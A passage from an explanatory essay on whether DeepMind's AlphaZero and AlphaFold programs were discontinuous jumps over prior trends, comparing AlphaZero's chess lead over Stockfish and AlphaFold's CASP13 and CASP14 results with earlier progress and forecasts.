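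Earlier attempts had used only one of AlphaZero's two parts, a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. Programmers had built neural networks into alpha-beta engines since the 1990s, but the networks could not compete with faster handwritten formulas. One of these engines, Giraffe, came from the 2015 master's thesis of Matthew Lai, who later joined the AlphaZero team. Other programmers had tried Monte Carlo tree search without a strong network, and their engines were much weaker than the best. Many people had worked on chess, but this combination of methods had been largely neglected.

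AlphaZero also needed a large lab's computers. It passed Stockfish after four hours of training and finished training after nine, having played 44 million games against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate those games, which would have taken about five years on a single chip.

### Two matches against Stockfish

In the first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The journalist Peter Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published a response from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who thought the conditions had weakened Stockfish. Each program had a fixed one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put much work into how it decides when to take longer over a move. The version used was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had tested properly. Its hash table, the memory where it stores positions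 it has already analysed, was too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

Romstad also said that AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. He was only partly right, because AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs for training but played on a single machine with four.

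DeepMind ran a longer match in early 2018 and reported it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Stockfish had the processor cores it used in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading engine competition. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it also had a much larger hash table and tables of perfect endgame play.

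| | First match, 2017 | Second match, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |

AlphaZero still won clearly, but Romstad had been right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%.

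The match had again used the 2016 version of Stockfish, so DeepMind also tested a development version from January 2018. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that the result was almost the same. Another match gave Stockfish an opening book, a store of prepared first moves. Stockfish then won a substantial number of games as White, though AlphaZero still won overall. Lai said in forum posts, reproduced in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), that the team chose this book because Stockfish had generated it. Critics could have found a bad line in any other book and accused DeepMind of picking it on purpose.

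The second paper could not settle the objection about hardware. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and DeepMind designed AlphaZero for them, so no machine would run both at their best.

### The lead in Elo points and years

AlphaZero scored 28 + 36 = 64 points out of 100 in the first match. If we put this score into the Elo formula and solve for the rating gap d, we get:

0.64 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

10^(−d/400) = 1/0.64 − 1 = 0.5625

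d = −400 × log₁₀(0.5625) ≈ 100

Because there were only 100 games, the true figure could easily be 35 points higher or lower. At the Swedish list's rate of 54 points a year, 100 points is 1.9 years of progress. The opponent was a year old, so AlphaZero was roughly one year ahead of the trend.

The same calculation for the second match gives a lead of only 52 points, about one year of progress. That lead is over Stockfish 8, which was more than a year old by then, but AlphaZero did about equally well against the January 2018 version, so one year ahead of the trend again seems a fair estimate. The version of AlphaZero that DeepMind trained on Go won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so the method was not weaker than the one behind the jump in Go.

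The difference between one year in chess and about ten in Go is what one would expect if neglect mattered. In their 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to interpret the Alpha programs. Christiano argued that DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because others had invested so little in it. Yudkowsky tentatively expected the Alpha programs to show a jump in the chess trend too, but could not remember anyone reporting one.

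Draws may make AlphaZero's chess lead look smaller than it was. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 decisive games in the second match. If it had won all 161, its lead would still have been only 56 Elo points, because the 839 draws pull the score towards 50%. Counting only the decisive games would give a lead of 565 points, or ten years at the Swedish rate, which is far too high because the Swedish ratings count draws too. But draws are more common between very strong engines, so a point of Elo is probably harder to gain now than it was in 1990.

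AlphaZero's lead can also be measured in thinking time. Pete reports that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much as AlphaZero. The lead was therefore equal to between three and five doublings of computer speed, or seven to ten years of better hardware if speed doubles every two years. The lead over the whole trend was shorter, because engines were also gaining from better software, but it may well have been more than one year, so the one-year figure is best read as a low estimate.

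### How other engines adopted neural networks

DeepMind published its method, and other programmers soon rebuilt it as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Albert Silver (2018) reported in *Leela Chess Zero* that after about two months of work the engine was playing at a rating of around 2,700 on good hardware. In early 2019 it lost the TCEC final to Stockfish 49½ to 50½, and in May it won the next one 53½ to 46½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. So within eighteen months of DeepMind's first paper, an open project had built an engine of this type about as strong as the best conventional one.

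Stockfish regained the title in October 2019, still with its handwritten formula. In January 2020 its developers rated their new version 150 points above the one that had lost to AlphaZero. This does not prove that the new version would have beaten AlphaZero, because games between versions of one program can inflate ratings, as they did for AlphaGo. Still, in about three years, ordinary development had improved Stockfish by more than AlphaZero's measured lead.

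Stockfish's neural network came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They had developed NNUE, a network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Each move changes only a few pieces, so the engine only has to recalculate part of the network. Hisayori Noda brought NNUE to Stockfish in 2019, and it became part of the main program in August 2020. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and used the network to score positions. The network learned from the scores that moderate-depth searches had given to millions of positions, so a single quick estimate could capture some of the benefit of looking ahead. AlphaZero had shown how well learned evaluation could work in chess, but Stockfish did not copy its search or its large network.

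Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games and 89 points over 40,000 slower games with more processor threads (*Introducing NNUE evaluation*). The next release, Stockfish 12, also included other improvements made since January, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put its total gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points. Larry Kaufman develops Komodo, a rival engine, so he had no reason to favor Stockfish. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), he reported gains of 112 to 116 points in separate tests, even though the new version examined about a quarter fewer positions per second in one of them.

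A gain of 90 points is a little under two years of progress at the Swedish list's rate, but it hardly shows on that list. Stockfish 12 led at the end of 2020 with 3,573 points, 44 more than the previous year's leader, which is less than an average year's gain. Christiano thought the effect would take one more year to appear on the list, once programmers had refined the networks. At the end of 2021 the top rating was only 5 points higher.

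Stockfish's developers, who worked with the Leela team on a better network, reported that their engine gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021. They removed the handwritten formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. In Stockfish's own tests, the benefit of neural networks kept growing for three years after the engine adopted them, while ratings on the Swedish list were almost flat. Draws may explain some of the difference.

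### Other differences between chess and Go

Neglect is only one of several differences between chess and Go. Alpha-beta engines had passed the best humans in chess twenty years before AlphaZero, while Go programs had never had a reliable way to judge positions. Neural networks might have helped more in Go even if thousands of people had worked on it. AlphaZero's convolutional network, which relies on local patterns, also suits Go better than chess, where a queen can attack from the far side of the board. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that a transformer, which can link distant squares directly, was nearly 300 rating points stronger than Leela's best convolutional network when both chose moves without search.

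The results in shogi, a third game, do not settle the matter. In the first paper, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, the reigning computer champion, a lead of about 400 rating points. Draws are rare in shogi, so the lead may be larger than in chess partly because the rating scale is less compressed. Shogi programs had also only recently started beating human champions, so they may have had more room for improvement. Estimating how many years of progress 400 points represented would require a long rating record for shogi, like the Swedish one for chess.

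DeepMind also wanted one method that could learn several games, rather than the strongest possible chess engine, and it used nearly the same settings for every game. It left out opening books, endgame tables and the search refinements that chess programmers had developed, though Silver and colleagues thought that some of these would probably have made AlphaZero stronger. Later Leela networks did much better than AlphaZero's on chess puzzles, according to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). A DeepMind team that had worked only on chess for two years, as the AlphaGo team had on Go, would probably have finished further ahead of Stockfish.

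## Protein structure: AlphaFold at CASP13 in 2018

DeepMind's game programs could produce their own training data through self-play. AlphaFold, the protein program DeepMind entered in a public test in 2018, had to learn from measurements laboratories had collected over decades. It also faced far more competitors than AlphaGo had.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that living things link together in a particular order. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA fairly easily, but measuring the shape is difficult and slow. Structure prediction is the attempt to work out the shape from the sequence.

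*Deep Learning for de novo structure modelling*, Senior's slides on the DeepMind project, lists some features that made the problem suitable for machine learning. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 146,000 measured structures, and a regular competition provided a benchmark with well-defined goals. But the archive was small compared with the 15 million labelled images available for image recognition, and many of its entries closely resembled one another.

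### How CASP scores predictions

In 1994, John Moult and others founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition held every two years. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet made public. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing who made the predictions. In the thirteenth round, CASP13, 98 research groups from 21 countries submitted more than 57,000 predictions, according to the organisers' report, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019).

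Some targets resemble a protein whose structure is already known. Entrants can use that structure as a template and adjust it, which CASP calls template-based modelling. If a search of known sequences finds no template, the target belongs to the harder free-modelling category, in which AlphaFold became famous. Assessors divide large proteins into domains, parts that fold more or less independently, and score each domain separately.

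The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of residues that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions when the predicted shape is laid over the real one. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a prediction places 30% of residues within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, its score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60. If every residue were exactly 3 ångströms out, the score would be 50, because all of them would be within the 4 and 8 ångström limits but none within the 1 and 2 ångström limits.

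According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, a random model typically scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many of the atomic details are too. Researchers also use the TM-score, a scale from 0 to 1 on which anything above 0.5 counts as the correct fold.

### A plateau that had already ended

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who competed in CASP13 with his own program, plotted the average GDT_TS of the top two groups in free modelling at each round. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), a blog post written just after the meeting, he described the curve as basically flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. It rose slightly at CASP11 and substantially at CASP12 in 2016.

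The rise came from co-evolution. Two residues that are far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation changes one of them, a matching change in the other can keep the protein working, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves. A program can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and search for such pairs. Finding enough of them shows which parts of the chain touch, which narrows down the possible shapes.

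Simple correlations are misleading, however, because if residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Newer statistical methods separate direct links from indirect ones by considering all pairs at once. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), the peer-reviewed version of the blog post, traces the underlying method to 1999, when researchers could test it only in simulations because databases held too few related sequences. The method began to work on real proteins about ten years later, after DNA sequencing had filled the databases.

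Deep neural networks brought a further gain. Jinbo Xu's group treated the table of all residue pairs as an image and trained a residual network, the type that also improved AlphaGo Zero, to predict which pairs were in contact. The network could use patterns across the whole table instead of classifying each pair separately. Xu's group did not finish the method in time to affect its structure predictions at CASP12, but by CASP13 several groups were using similar networks. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that one of these groups, at the University of Missouri, ranked third of 98.

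The organisers measured how often the most confident predictions of contact between distant parts of the chain were correct. For many years the best figure stayed at little more than 20%. It reached 47% at CASP12, one of the largest gains in any CASP measure, and 70% at CASP13.

Progress is less clear in the three-dimensional models. When Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared the best model from any group for each target, they saw very limited overall improvement in the rounds just before CASP13. AlQuraishi's curve shows the recovery earlier because it follows the leading groups in the free-modelling category, where co-evolution helped most. But the contact figures leave little doubt that the methods were improving quickly before DeepMind arrived. Many groups kept trying throughout the plateau, so it seems to have lasted so long mainly because they lacked the sequence data and the statistics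 to exploit it.

### How AlphaFold predicted a shape

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), describes AlphaFold. Like its rivals, AlphaFold began by collecting related sequences and extracting signs of co-evolution from them. A convolutional network then estimated the distance between each pair of residues, giving a probability for each of 64 equal intervals between 2 and 22 ångströms. The network was trained on about 29,000 protein domains of known structure.

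Probabilities for separate pairs don't yet make a shape, and the most likely distances may contradict one another. AlphaFold therefore converted them into an energy function, which is low when a shape agrees with the predictions and high when it does not. The main part of it was

V = −Σ log [ P(d) / P_ref(d) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of residues. P(d) is the probability the network assigns to the distance d between a pair in the proposed shape. P_ref(d) is the probability of that distance for a typical pair in a protein of the same length, which a second, smaller network estimated without the sequence as input. If the typical probability is 0.05 and the main network assigns 0.50, the pair adds −2.3 to the energy; if it assigns 0.01, the pair adds 1.6. Two smaller terms favoured plausible angles between neighbouring residues and kept atoms from overlapping.

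DeepMind smoothed the probabilities into continuous curves, so the energy function had a slope everywhere. The program could then use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the angles in the chain a little in whichever direction lowers the energy. A few hundred steps were usually enough to settle on a shape. DeepMind repeated the descent 5,000 times for each chain from different starting points and looked for the shape with the lowest energy.

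Earlier programs had searched by changing a short section of the chain, keeping the change if it lowered the energy, and repeating this many thousands of times. DeepMind also began CASP13 with such a method but switched to gradient descent partway through the competition. Gradient descent was simpler and more accurate in every category.

Like AlphaFold, Xu's RaptorX and the program from Yang Zhang's group used co-evolution and deep networks. The three programs differed in what their networks predicted and in how they turned the predictions into a shape. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* describes how Zhang's group used predicted contacts to guide I-TASSER, an established program that assembles fragments of known structures.

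| | Zhang group | Xu's RaptorX | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for each pair of residues | Whether they touch | Probabilities of different distances | Probabilities of different distances |
| What the folding step used | Contacts | A lower and an upper limit for each distance | The full set of probabilities |
| Folding method | I-TASSER's assembly of fragments | CNS, an existing program that finds shapes within given limits | Gradient descent on a smooth energy function |
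| Templates | Yes | No | No |

RaptorX therefore had much the same information about distances as AlphaFold but reduced it to two limits before folding the protein. Zhang's group had less informative predictions but a much more sophisticated folding program.

### The size of the lead

AlphaFold came first in free modelling by a wide margin. It produced models with a TM-score of at least 0.7 for 24 of the 43 domains that had no template or only a doubtful one, while the next best group did so for 14. AlQuraishi reports that Zhang's group came first in template-based modelling. Senior and colleagues put AlphaFold fourth in that category when assessors counted only each group's first-choice model, a strong result for a program that used no templates.

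To judge how unusual the free-modelling result was, AlQuraishi took the average gain per round from CASP10 to CASP12 as the expected gain. AlphaFold's score was about 1.8 times that far above the best of CASP12. Zhang's group, in second place, improved by almost exactly the expected amount. A round lasts two years, so AlphaFold's lead over the recent trend was

1.8 × 2 − 2 = 1.6 years

This is closer to AlphaZero's lead of about one year in chess than to the decade-long lead in Go. AlQuraishi also pointed out that the field had gained about as much between CASP11 and CASP12, from a lower starting point, and that hardly any newspapers had reported it.

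The result depends heavily on where the trend begins. If the flat decade ran from 2002 to 2012 with no improvement at all, two rounds' worth of normal gains took fourteen years, or seven years each. At that rate, AlphaFold made 12.6 years of progress in two years, a jump of 10.6 years, which just passes AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate one. But Zhang's group would also have been five years ahead of the trend, so part of AlphaFold's jump would reflect a recovery that was already under way. The shorter trend seems better for isolating what DeepMind added, though it rests on only three rounds, and AlQuraishi himself advised treating it with great caution. The targets were at least comparable, since the organisers found only very small differences in average free-modelling difficulty over the last three rounds.

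The choice of score affects how much work seemed to remain more than it affects the size of the jump. On GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS, the leading groups were much further from a perfect score. An average can also hide errors in the small region where a drug would bind. AlQuraishi estimated that if AlphaFold's pace continued, average GDT_TS might reach about 85 within four years, which would arguably solve the problem of predicting the overall fold. But AlQuraishi saw no strong reason to expect that pace to continue, partly because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

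### Ideas and engineering

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from the engineering of its distance network. The ideas were to use the whole distribution of distances as an energy function and to correct it for what is typical of any protein. The network was hundreds of layers deep and, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, had about 21 million parameters. It used techniques for relating distant parts of the protein chain without running out of memory. Other machine learning researchers already knew these techniques, but nobody had applied them to proteins.

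Later experiments support parts of this estimate. Senior and colleagues removed one part of the energy function at a time. Without the distance term, the average TM-score on their test proteins fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. Without the correction for typical distances, the score stayed close to 0.64, although AlQuraishi had understood at the meeting that this correction made a large difference.

A university program called trRosetta provides a rough check on AlQuraishi's division into halves. In *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations*, Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2020) first built a plain version, combining a network that predicted contacts about as well as earlier academic ones with a folding step modelled on AlphaFold's. On 31 free-modelling targets from CASP13, it averaged a TM-score of 0.537, compared with 0.491 for Zhang's automated server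 and 0.587 for AlphaFold, so it closed about half the gap between them. The agreement with AlQuraishi's guess may be partly luck, since the plain version used newer sequence data and Rosetta, a well-developed modelling program from David Baker's laboratory.

AlQuraishi also argued that Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu had the better predictions and Zhang the better folding program, but they worked separately and largely in secret. Without DeepMind, the field might have combined the two by CASP14, two years later, though AlQuraishi called this highly speculative. Yang and colleagues found that folding Xu's distance predictions with Rosetta instead of CNS raised the average TM-score from 0.36 to 0.45, so the predictions contained information that RaptorX had not used. That score is still well below AlphaFold's, so a combined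 system would probably have needed a better network as well.

### In what sense the problem was neglected

Many more researchers worked on protein structure than on Go. AlQuraishi put the number in the low hundreds, spread over dozens of academic groups, while DeepMind's team had about ten people. The problem was also famous and important to biology. It was hardly neglected in the sense that few capable people had tried to solve it.

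AlQuraishi thought the researchers were badly organised for the task. Because CASP took place every two years, groups tended to guard their discoveries until the results came out, and then spent time rediscovering what others already knew. Machine learning researchers usually shared results within months, and members of DeepMind's team could do so every day. Xu did publish a paper on distance prediction a few weeks before the CASP13 results, but that was too late for rivals to use it.

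Academic laboratories also employed almost no well-paid software engineers, which limited how many designs they could try. AlphaFold's simple final design followed a long series of more complicated attempts. Computing power for the final system was a smaller obstacle. Each network trained for about five days on eight GPUs, or 40 GPU-days, though the discarded experiments must have added substantially to the total.

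The most obvious neglect was by drug companies, which, according to AlQuraishi, had spent virtually nothing on methods for predicting structures, even though they had more to gain from them than Google did. He compared this to technology companies ignoring image recognition until a drug company won the field's main competition. He knew many people in the drug industry and had seen no sign of private programs, though some might have existed.

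Protein-specific energy functions were also neglected. Xu had helped to build them in 2012, but few groups used them because most assumed that a good prediction needed an elaborate folding program. DeepMind made the same assumption at first, but it had the resources to test the alternative. It also had academic help from David Jones of University College London, an AlphaFold co-author who had worked on structure prediction for many years. AlphaFold relied on public structures, public sequence databases and parts of Rosetta as well. DeepMind's contribution was large, but it was the last stage of work that universities had mostly done.

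### How quickly academics caught up

AlQuraishi reasoned that if half the gain came from simple ideas, academic groups should soon be able to improve substantially. In December 2018, DeepMind had no plans to release its code, but its researchers explained the method at the CASP13 meeting. Yang and colleagues posted their first paper on trRosetta in November 2019, before DeepMind's paper appeared in a journal.

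The full version of trRosetta predicted the relative orientation of each pair of residues as well as the distance between them. Using distances alone, it achieved an average TM-score of 0.592 on the CASP13 targets, about level with AlphaFold, through better use of related sequences and a deeper network. Adding orientations raised the score to 0.625. Each of its five networks trained for about nine days on a single GPU, and the group released all its code. Yang and colleagues wrote that their laboratory had relatively little experience with deep learning and that standard software packages had made the work possible.

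trRosetta had an advantage in this comparison. AlphaFold made its predictions blind, whereas Yang and colleagues worked on targets whose structures were already public and could use sequences collected since the competition. They excluded structures released after the start of CASP13 from the training data, but acknowledged that they might still be overestimating their lead and that only another blind test could confirm it. In the next competition, CASP14, Baker's group ranked second among the human-guided entries, according to Yang Lab's *trRosetta News*, behind DeepMind's new program, AlphaFold 2.

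## Protein structure: AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 in 2020 and what followed

DeepMind's first AlphaFold was about a year and a half ahead of the recent trend at CASP13 in 2018, and a university group roughly matched it within a year. DeepMind entered a completely different program, AlphaFold 2, in CASP14 in 2020. It was so much more accurate that the organisers declared structure prediction solved for single protein chains.

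### The result at CASP14

In a second blog post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi reported that AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, compared with about a third for the first AlphaFold.

AlQuraishi worried that the targets might have been unusually easy, or that there might have been many failures that the median did not reflect. But the organisers' own measure rated the targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, and only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five proteins belonged to complexes of several chains, which AlphaFold 2 did not model. Laboratories had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance, and structures determined this way may be floppy.

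John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said that on moderately difficult targets the best of the other teams typically scored 75 and AlphaFold 2 about 90 (Scientific American, *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, 2020). The gap looks larger when measured as a distance. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. GDT_TS understates such differences near the top of its scale, because above about 95 the prediction already matches the measurement to within experimental error.

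CASP also ranks groups by a summed z-score, which adds up how far each prediction stands above the average entry. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives the first AlphaFold 68.3 on the harder CASP13 targets, and the runner-up 48.2. At CASP14, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The two competitions are only roughly comparable, but DeepMind's total rose from 1.4 times the runner-up's to 2.6 times. AlphaFold 2 had this lead even though Baker's group had already built on the first AlphaFold's ideas in trRosetta.

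### Years ahead of forecast

After CASP13, AlQuraishi wrote that average GDT_TS might reach about 85 by 2022 if AlphaFold's pace continued. In December 2020 he added that he had also thought in 2018, but had not written down, that it would take ten years before most targets scored above 90.

2028 − 2020 = 8 years ahead of forecast

He also gave the expected date as the late 2020s and as the end of the decade, so his estimate could be anywhere from seven to ten years.

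AlQuraishi was recalling his earlier view in the week of a great surprise, which may have made that view seem more cautious than it was. But he was not alone. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist and former CASP assessor, told Scientific American that she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime. AlQuraishi's written forecast also proved too low. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the best CASP14 predictions, most of which were DeepMind's, averaged only slightly below 90. So AlphaFold 2 was more than two years early even if the first AlphaFold's unusual pace had become normal.

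AlQuraishi's forecast was quite accurate for every group except DeepMind. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 he judged that the second-placed group's results were about in line with that.

AI Impacts' formula uses a straight line through past scores. On that line, the step from 80 to 90 takes as long as the step from 40 to 50, and scores eventually pass 100. AlQuraishi expected the last details to come much more slowly than the overall shape, and thought they might even require physical simulation. His forecast is therefore a better baseline near the top of the scale, though a more subjective one. Measured against it, the jump was about eight years, close to the decade in Go, on a problem that had many more researchers.

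As in Go, the lab's first public success was closer to the trend than its later work. The AlphaFold team first tried to improve its 2018 program but, by John Jumper's account in Scientific American, "hit the wall", and then designed a new one. An estimate of the effect of DeepMind's entry based on CASP13 alone would have been 1.6 years.

Microsoft and the Chinese technology company Tencent also entered CASP14, and about half of all teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries. Neither company produced anything like AlphaFold 2, so a large company's entry is not enough to produce a sudden advance. The comparison may be unfair, because we don't know whether either company made as much effort as DeepMind, which named 18 people as joint first authors of its CASP14 abstract.

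### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Like the first AlphaFold, AlphaFold 2 begins by collecting related sequences from other organisms and lining them up in a table called an alignment. Each row is one sequence, and each column is one position in the chain. Earlier programs reduced this table to statistics about which pairs of positions change together, and gave only those to a neural network. AlphaFold 2's network receives the sequences themselves, so it can learn which ones to ignore and may find patterns that involve more than two positions. Unlike the first AlphaFold, it can also use templates.

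The network keeps two tables and improves both as it goes. One is the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 entries. They hold whatever the network has worked out about how the two residues relate. Jumper and colleagues call the part that updates the tables the Evoformer. It has 48 blocks, and each one does roughly the following:

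1. It updates the alignment table with attention, an operation that computes how much each entry should draw on each of the others. The pair table influences these weights, so residues that seem close in space can share more information.
2. It combines the columns for each two positions, across all the sequences, and adds the result to the pair table.
3. It updates each pair of residues using the triangles that the pair forms with every third residue.

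The third step helps make the entries consistent with a single shape. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. The first AlphaFold left contradictions of this kind to its folding step, but AlphaFold 2 can remove many of them while it is still processing the sequences.

A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid body with its own position and orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves them in repeated small steps. It does not have to keep the chain connected as it moves them, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once. A penalty added late in training reduces the number of badly joined residues, and a short physical simulation after prediction corrects remaining flaws.

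Training compares the final coordinates with the measured ones. The main quantity it reduces is

error = average over all k and i of min(dᵢₖ, c)

The distance dᵢₖ is how far apart the predicted and measured positions of atom i are when the two structures are lined up so that residue k has the same position and orientation in both. The cap c stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. Because the calculation uses every residue as a reference point, an atom has to be placed correctly relative to its surroundings. The calculation also penalises mirror images, which comparing only the distances between atoms would miss, because those distances are the same in a shape and its mirror image.

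Training uses this error to adjust the whole network, from the part that reads the alignment to the part that makes the final movement of the residues. This end-to-end training was one of the main differences from the 2018 program, whose network did not do any of the folding. AlQuraishi and another group had each published an end-to-end program earlier, but neither program made full use of related sequences or was competitive.

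AlphaFold 2 also runs its own output through the network again, which DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks let it refine a prediction 192 times. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted structure after each block. The prediction for one bacterial protein reached its final structure within the first few blocks. For a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged parts of the structure repeatedly and needed nearly all 192 steps.

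### Training data, computing power and the value of each part

The network learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank released by the end of April 2018. Measured structures exist for only about 100,000 distinct proteins, while databases hold billions of sequences. DeepMind used self-distillation to learn from some of the proteins without known structures. It trained a network on the measured structures, used it to predict about 356,000 others, and kept the predictions that the network scored as reliable. Then it trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the measured structures. The new network received cropped chains and thinned-out alignments, so it had to predict the same structures from less information.

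Self-distillation is a limited substitute for the self-play that DeepMind's game programs used, because it adds no new measurements. It also needs a first network that is already right fairly often and gives reliable confidence estimates.

Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. AlQuraishi considered this a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. At CASP14, each prediction used between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and AlQuraishi could not work out why. Part of the reason was that the program ran each protein several times with different samples of the alignment. DeepMind later found that these repeated runs made almost no difference to accuracy. Without them, and with faster code, one network can predict the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one GPU.

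Jumper and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No self-distillation | Still high, but considerably lower |
| No recycling | Markedly lower |
| One type of triangle update instead of two | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Without BFD, a large sequence database | 0.4 points of GDT lower |
| Without MGnify, another sequence database | 0.7 points lower |
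| Without either database | 6.1 points lower |
| No repeated runs with different alignment samples | Almost none |
| No physical simulation at the end | None |

AlphaFold 2's result depended on more than one invention. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the program, interprets the experiments as showing many mechanisms whose contributions largely add up to the whole. This is more consistent with a large team testing many ideas on one problem than with a single neglected method that anybody might have tried.

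The two databases contain many sequences from soil, the sea and other environments. Either could mostly replace the other, but with neither, some proteins had very few known relatives and a handful of predictions got more than 20 points worse. Accuracy drops substantially below about 30 related sequences, and sequences beyond the first 100 or so add little. DeepMind had helped to build BFD, but its advantage did not come from secret data, because it released the database publicly and several other CASP14 teams used it.

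### From single proteins to complexes

DeepMind's researchers said much less about their method at CASP14 than they had at CASP13, and AlQuraishi complained that their talk barely described it. Baker's group still built RoseTTAFold from the general ideas. Like AlphaFold 2, it passed information back and forth between an alignment, a table of pairs and a set of coordinates, and it came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The two groups' journal papers appeared on the same day in July 2021. DeepMind also released its code, and most later programs started from that.

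Many proteins work only as complexes of several chains. AlQuaraishi had predicted that moving from single chains to complexes would be easier than solving single chains had been, although he guessed that there were only about a tenth as many measured complexes to learn from. DeepMind retrained its network on complexes and released AlphaFold-Multimer in 2021. At CASP15 the next year, entrants produced a successful model for 90% of complexes, compared with 31% at CASP14. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the increase directly to AlphaFold methods. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, say that all the winning strategies at CASP15 built on AlphaFold 2.

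In 2024 DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules bound to proteins. It became available as a web service at the start of CASP16. For single proteins, it made little difference to the top scores, which had risen slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly moved in 2024. For every target, at least one group got the overall fold right. AlphaFold 3 mostly helped by producing fewer bad predictions. On seven targets, it scored more than 10 points higher than a standard AlphaFold 2 server.

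The CASP17 organisers write that the CASP16 results suggest a "performance plateau" (CASP, 2026). For single proteins, this is probably because scores have reached their ceiling. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions now match the measured structures as closely as experimental error allows, and in three cases the predictions helped identify possible improvements to those structures.

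Predictions of protein complexes still have room to improve. The best entries averaged about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they reproduced the contacts between chains. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies bound to their antigens were especially difficult because the two partners have not evolved together, so their sequences give no clue about where they touch.

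### RNA, drug molecules and changing shapes

CASP16 also tested problems for which there is much less data, and deep learning did worse on most of them.

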